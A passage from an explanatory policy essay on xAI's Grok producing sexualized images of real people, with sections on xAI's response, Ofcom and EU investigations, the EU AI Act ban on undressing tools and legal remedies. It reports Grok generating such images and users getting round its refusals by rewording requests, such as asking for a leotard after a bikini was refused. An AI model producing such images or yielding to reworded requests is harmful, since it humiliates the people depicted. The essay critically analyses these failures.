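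xAI's later replies don't suggest much concern either. It repeatedly answered Reuters' questions about the tests with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies", according to dev.ua. Ignorance is therefore a plausible explanation for late December but not for the second week of January, when the company's conduct looks more like willful indifference. French prosecutors suspect something worse, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. They have not proved this.

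### Which remedy each reading supports

If xAI didn't know that Grok would produce sexualized images of real people, it needed better tests. Reuters reporters exposed the fault with a few dozen prompts, and xAI's staff could have done the same before December 29. A staged release might also have helped, with xAI first giving the feature to a small group and reviewing what they made. After that, repeatedly correcting the faults it found should have worked.

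If a company is indifferent to the harm, someone has to make continuing more expensive than stopping, because more testing would not change its behavior. Fines, lawsuits and the threat of a ban can all do this, but only if the company expects them to happen and to cost more than it gains.

X put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson said that people who get Grok to produce illegal material will face the same penalties as people who upload it, TechSpot reported. That is reasonable, and it supports suspending accounts and prosecuting the worst offenders, but police could investigate only a small fraction of the people behind millions of images. Prompting Grok also differs from uploading, because an uploader has made or found the picture elsewhere, whereas here the company's own product made the picture and its own account posted it.

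Judged by the five questions, this harm should have been easy to stop. The images were public from the first day, and xAI could change Grok for everyone at once. Users worked around refusals, for example by asking for a leotard when Grok refused a bikini, but other companies' chatbots refused such requests. xAI mainly lacked a reason to act, since the feature was bringing people to the site. X's first limit also affected the wrong people, because it took image generation away from everyone who didn't pay, including harmless users, and left it available to abusive subscribers.

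### Investigations in 2026

Britain moved quickly at first. On January 12, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which requires sites to assess the risk of illegal content, limit its spread and remove it promptly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

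On February 3 Ofcom decided that the Act gave it no jurisdiction over xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert. Katten, a law firm, explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of an image on X but not its creation in Grok's separate app. The British privacy regulator opened its own investigation, which could cover some of what Ofcom could not.

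In February and March Ofcom planned to run its own tests of X and Grok, using accounts it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as it stood on October 14. Ofcom had discovered that some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X, and X had corrected this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months after the case started, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. Some of that time is needed for fairness, since the law entitles X to respond before Ofcom reaches a decision.

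The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the investigation was still running in December. Vergnolle considers it a test of the whole law, because no kind of content is more clearly illegal than child abuse images, and notes that the US government has been pressing Europe to enforce the law less. If X can leave Grok out of its risk reports without consequences, other platforms can do the same with their riskiest products.

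France, India, Malaysia, Australia and Brazil also investigated. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and demanded that xAI stop producing such images. Plaintiffs in private lawsuits accuse the company of leaving out standard safeguards. By early December neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over the images.

Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the problem continues. X refused a data request that Fontana and colleagues made under the Digital Services Act, so they collected public posts through ten accounts of their own, probably in breach of X's rules. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says X also blocked its research. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the site's problem with AI-made sexual images goes well beyond Grok.

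### The EU's ban on undressing tools

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

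The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban prohibits selling tools designed for this purpose, selling general tools without reasonable safeguards against it, and using any tool to do it. The rule about safeguards matters most for Grok, which has many legitimate uses. Lawmakers did not require perfect safeguards, so regulators will have to decide what is reasonable. They could start by giving the same prompts to several companies' products, as Reuters did. If three of four products refuse, the fourth company would struggle to argue that refusing is too difficult.

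However, the AI Act's new ban may not cover many of the pictures that Grok posted in January. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's wording, which refers to intimate parts and sexual activities. A picture of a colleague in a bikini may show neither. Lawmakers had a reason to limit the ban this way, because a wider one could cover swimwear advertisements and political cartoons. But xAI could apparently comply and still let users make pictures that humiliate people.

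Enforcement of the EU ban has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge the law, but the only site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that the ban can work when the operator is under EU jurisdiction. Member states also have to name an authority to enforce the ban, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, according to 81 members of the European Parliament, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper system.

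The Commission is also pressing companies that lead people to these tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission sent formal questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta. This resembles DNA order screening, where a few suppliers can block many customers whom nobody could track down individually. An anonymous operator can move a website to another country in a day, but the site will lose most of its visitors if they can't find it.

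Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. That is a good question for X, but the Act's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines, not to small undressing websites. The two laws complement each other if both are enforced.

### What the law can reach once an image has spread

Laws on these images can apply to the user, the platform or the toolmaker.

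| Aimed at | Examples | What it can reach | What it has trouble reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | British crime of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent; American federal crime of publishing one | People whom the police can identify | Anonymous or foreign users; copies already online |
| The platform | Online Safety Act; Digital Services Act; removal duty in the American Take It Down Act | Public posts and copies on the same site | Images made in private; copies on other sites and phones |
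| The toolmaker | EU ban on undressing tools | New images, including private ones | Images that already exist; operators abroad; models people run at home |

Punishing the user may deter others, but it doesn't remove the picture. Laws against publishing such images are also harder to apply to Grok users, who could argue that they only requested the image and that Grok's account published it. Britain's newer offence, in force since early 2026, avoids this problem by covering the request itself.

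A ban on tools can stop an image from being made, which is the best result for the person it would have shown. It is least effective against open-weight models, and earlier research that Fontana and colleagues cite found many downloadable models for making fakes of real people.

Only the platform can remove an image from its site quickly, and it is much more likely to do so when the law gives it a reason. In a 2024 study, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported some images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. American copyright law can make a site pay if it ignores such a report, and at the time no federal law did the same for intimate images.

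Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This requirement came too late for the January images, and like the EU's ban, it mostly covers nudity and sexual acts. It also depends on the victim finding the image. In Britain, Ofcom warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

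Software can find identical copies of an image by comparing short digital fingerprints, and some systems also recognize cropped or resized copies. They can't search private chats on another service or a stranger's phone. If a woman's colleagues see the picture on the first afternoon, removing it two days later does little for her. Blocking Grok from generating it would have protected her far more.
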